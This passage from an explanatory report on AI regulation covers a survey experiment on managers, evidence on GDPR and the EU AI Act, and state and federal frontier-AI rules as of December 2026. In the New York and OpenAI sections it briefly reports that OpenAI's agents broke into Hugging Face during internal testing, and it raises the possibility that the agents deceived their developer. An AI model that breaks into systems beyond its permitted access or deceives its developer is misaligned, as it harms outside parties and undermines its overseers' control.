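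Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, ran an experiment on both choices. They surveyed more than a thousand American managers online and gave randomly chosen groups different information about the law:

- A possible general law on AI, like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large firms assess their own systems.
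- Rules from the agency that regulates the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare.
- A reminder that existing law on accidents, employment and civil rights already covers AI.
- Data privacy rules like California's Consumer Privacy Act.

In the survey, managers said how important various ethical issues were and how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year. The average was about 3.4 processes. Managers also divided a hypothetical AI budget among six uses.

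All four kinds of information led managers to give safety more importance and to plan to adopt less AI. The researchers' own summary, Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, reports that the trade-off was stronger in smaller firms. It appeared in healthcare and retail but not in the group covering carmakers and transport.

Three of the four treatments, all except privacy, led managers to move two to three percentage points of the budget into AI strategy, mainly from training employees to use AI and buying AI software. They also planned to hire more managers, but not additional technical staff.

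Complements can produce the same pattern as substitutes, with more concern for safety and less AI. News of a law may make managers expect AI to be more expensive and also value safety more. In the worked example with c = 0.5, suppose the first effect lowers a from 2 to 1.5 and the second raises b from 1 to 1.5. AI then falls from 3.33 to 3.00 and safety rises from 2.67 to 3.00. The experiment shows the combined effect of regulatory news, so it can't isolate how safety practices affect the value of AI.

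The treatment that reminded managers of existing law also lowered planned adoption, even though it announced no new duty. Some managers may have realised that they could be sued. If uncertainty about that risk discouraged them, clearer rules might restore some adoption without weakening protection.

The budget results are weaker evidence about safety. Brookings describes the strategy category as making AI fit the company's overall business strategy, which could include ethical issues but could also mean a sales plan. Cutting training might even make AI less safe, because untrained staff are worse at spotting its mistakes.

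These are also stated intentions, which managers did not have to act on. Cuéllar and colleagues published the paper online in April 2022, before generative AI spread through firms. The managers were considering technologies such as computer vision, which firms usually have to plan for. A law might now have less effect on the use of a chatbot that employees can open on their own, or more effect on the use of an agent that could move money.

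### What firms did under data and AI laws

Many AI systems use personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, raises the cost of some uses of AI and may increase trust in others. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) argues that the law encourages firms to build data governance, keep data use in-house and involve people in decisions. On this account, it restrains some businesses that rely heavily on data and makes others possible. The law could therefore complement some uses of AI and substitute for others, but these are predictions based on its design, not measured effects.

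The evidence shows most clearly that the effects of regulation differ by firm size. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, cites research by Peukert and colleagues in which the largest technology companies gained market share in advertising and analytics while smaller firms found it harder to compete. Fixed compliance costs would explain this. A £100,000 compliance programme takes 10% of revenue at a firm with sales of £1 million, but only 0.1% at a firm a hundred times larger. Fixed costs would also explain why small firms reacted more strongly in the American experiment.

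Some of the evidence on smaller firms is thin. One study in the review is based on 13 interviews with German data protection experts and a survey of 103. The review also mentions the more hopeful possibility that closer scrutiny could push smaller firms to compete on privacy.

The EU's AI Act is too new for good evidence of its effects. Patent filings and approvals of medical AI devices showed no lasting change after the EU announced the Act, but firms may not react much to duties that are years away. The Act seems to affect what companies write. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, in which 47% of those citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation calls the effect visible but not yet broad. A company can cite the Act without changing how it tests AI, so the citations are better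 evidence of the Act's reach than of safer AI.

These studies support the prediction that compliance costs weigh more on small firms. They can't show whether safety and capability are complements, because none of them measures both how much authority firms gave their AI and how closely they controlled it.

### The laws in force and on the way

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

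| Law or policy | Whom it covers | Main demands | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suppliers and users of AI for listed purposes | Risk management, logs and human oversight | Starts in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Documentation, plus risk assessment for the most capable models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
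| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Published safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Similar, with faster incident reports | Starts on January 1, 2027 |
| US federal framework | Developers that take part | Government access before release | Reportedly final since August, but unpublished |

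Of these, only the EU's rules for high-risk uses would directly bind the bank in the earlier examples. The American laws and the federal framework apply to the companies that train frontier models.

### The EU AI Act

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for listed high-risk uses now start on December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. Most of the rest of the Act began to apply in August 2026.

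One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that meets the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that those standards cover. The European Commission asked the standards bodies to finish by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but they missed both deadlines. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

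The case for the Act is strongest where the user of an AI system bears little of the harm. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses roughly match this theory. The Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan, but the bank's payment agent, whose mistakes the bank mostly pays for, fits the examples less clearly.

The delay therefore mainly affects people such as rejected loan applicants, who have to wait for the protection that banks have least reason to provide. But starting on time would also have had a drawback, since firms that didn't know what a good test looked like might have produced documents instead of testing.

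Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus delayed the requirements without fixing this. If she is right, some firms, like those with high fixed costs in the example, will avoid listed uses. However, ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the omnibus simplifies duties for smaller organisations. This should keep some of them in the market. The omnibus also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and that ban took effect on December 2.

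Another weakness, which *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) points out, is that manufacturers can declare their own conformity. This keeps costs down but makes it easier to comply only on paper, so a lot depends on whether national authorities test systems once they are on the market.

### California and New York

California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on each new model before release. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

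New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened a registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced an AI unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that specified today's tests might soon force developers to assign scarce researchers to useless tests. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that disclosure can supply the information future policy will need. That includes data that research still lacks on whether developers cut safety under pressure.

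Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and state bills then moved away from liability and towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, criticises SB 53 for giving up safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. By the reasoning above, dropping liability removed the rule that is hardest to satisfy with paperwork alone. Developers still face lawsuits, such as California's case against OpenAI, under older laws.

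Both states also dropped mandatory outside evaluation. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, California's legislature added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, so developers have to disclose only whether they used outside evaluators. New York made the same change. CSIS concludes that the states passed the bills that resembled what companies already did. Such a law changes little at first, but it can make abandoning those practices harder for a company when a rival starts to catch up.

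How much harder depends on the penalty. Under New York's law, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Suppose a company with revenue of $500 million expects a new model to raise that by 20%. Each week of delay costs it about $1.9 million in sales, so skipping a promised two-week test gains it $3.8 million, more than either fine. The original penalties, $10 million and $30 million according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, would have exceeded that gain. At a company a hundred times larger, even those would have been too small by themselves to deter skipping the test.

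A fine for breaking a framework also gives developers a reason to promise less. A promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise of two weeks of outside testing. A developer could also loosen its framework before a release, as long as it published the new version.

New York's definition of a critical safety incident leaves another gap. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified under either test. It could still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe, though lawyers could dispute at length whether they had.

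The law does better on AI that a company uses internally. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered the damage done by OpenAI's agents, which happened inside the company's own testing programme. But the summaries may stay confidential, and the state's first public report isn't due until 2028.

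Illinois goes further. A law signed in July 2026 requires independent audits of developers' safety practices starting in 2027, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Dunne. Audits could find problems that published frameworks leave out if the auditors can run their own tests and see which activities lack monitors. Audits that only check whether a company followed its own procedures will add cost without finding much.

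After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have been trying to repair its reputation. The request also fits the race models, in which a company that has just slowed down to become safer benefits from making its rivals do the same.

### Federal access before release

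In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for early access to new models. Developers would let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order says it doesn't create a licence, and Just Security explains that the order couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

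Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access until July. OpenAI then limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it more widely only after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to compulsory licensing. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but calls on Congress to set clear rules and let courts review such decisions.

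Government testing before release covers the safety practices that developers have the least reason to pay for themselves, such as tests for cyberattack capability. The government also has information about threats that companies lack. The James Madison Institute argues that the Commerce Department's voluntary testing already achieves this without a new law, and warns that any administration could use a mandatory checkpoint as a political tool.

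Under a voluntary scheme, labs face the problem in Gan's model, where a lab loses far more by waiting if its rivals don't wait too. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* raises similar doubts about what companies gain from taking part. A lab loses less if government testers work at the same time as its own, since it would have held the AI model back for its own tests anyway.

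Export controls on a single company are worse in this respect because they delay that company but not its rivals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also criticises the action for following no formal test or agreed threshold. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't tell which safety work would get its model approved, so it might spend the money on lobbying instead.

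Secrecy makes this worse. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. They also can't check whether the tests ever change a release, which would be the best sign that a safety practice is more than a written policy.

According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach. The more closely those models compete with American ones, the more a developer loses by waiting for a review that its rivals can skip.
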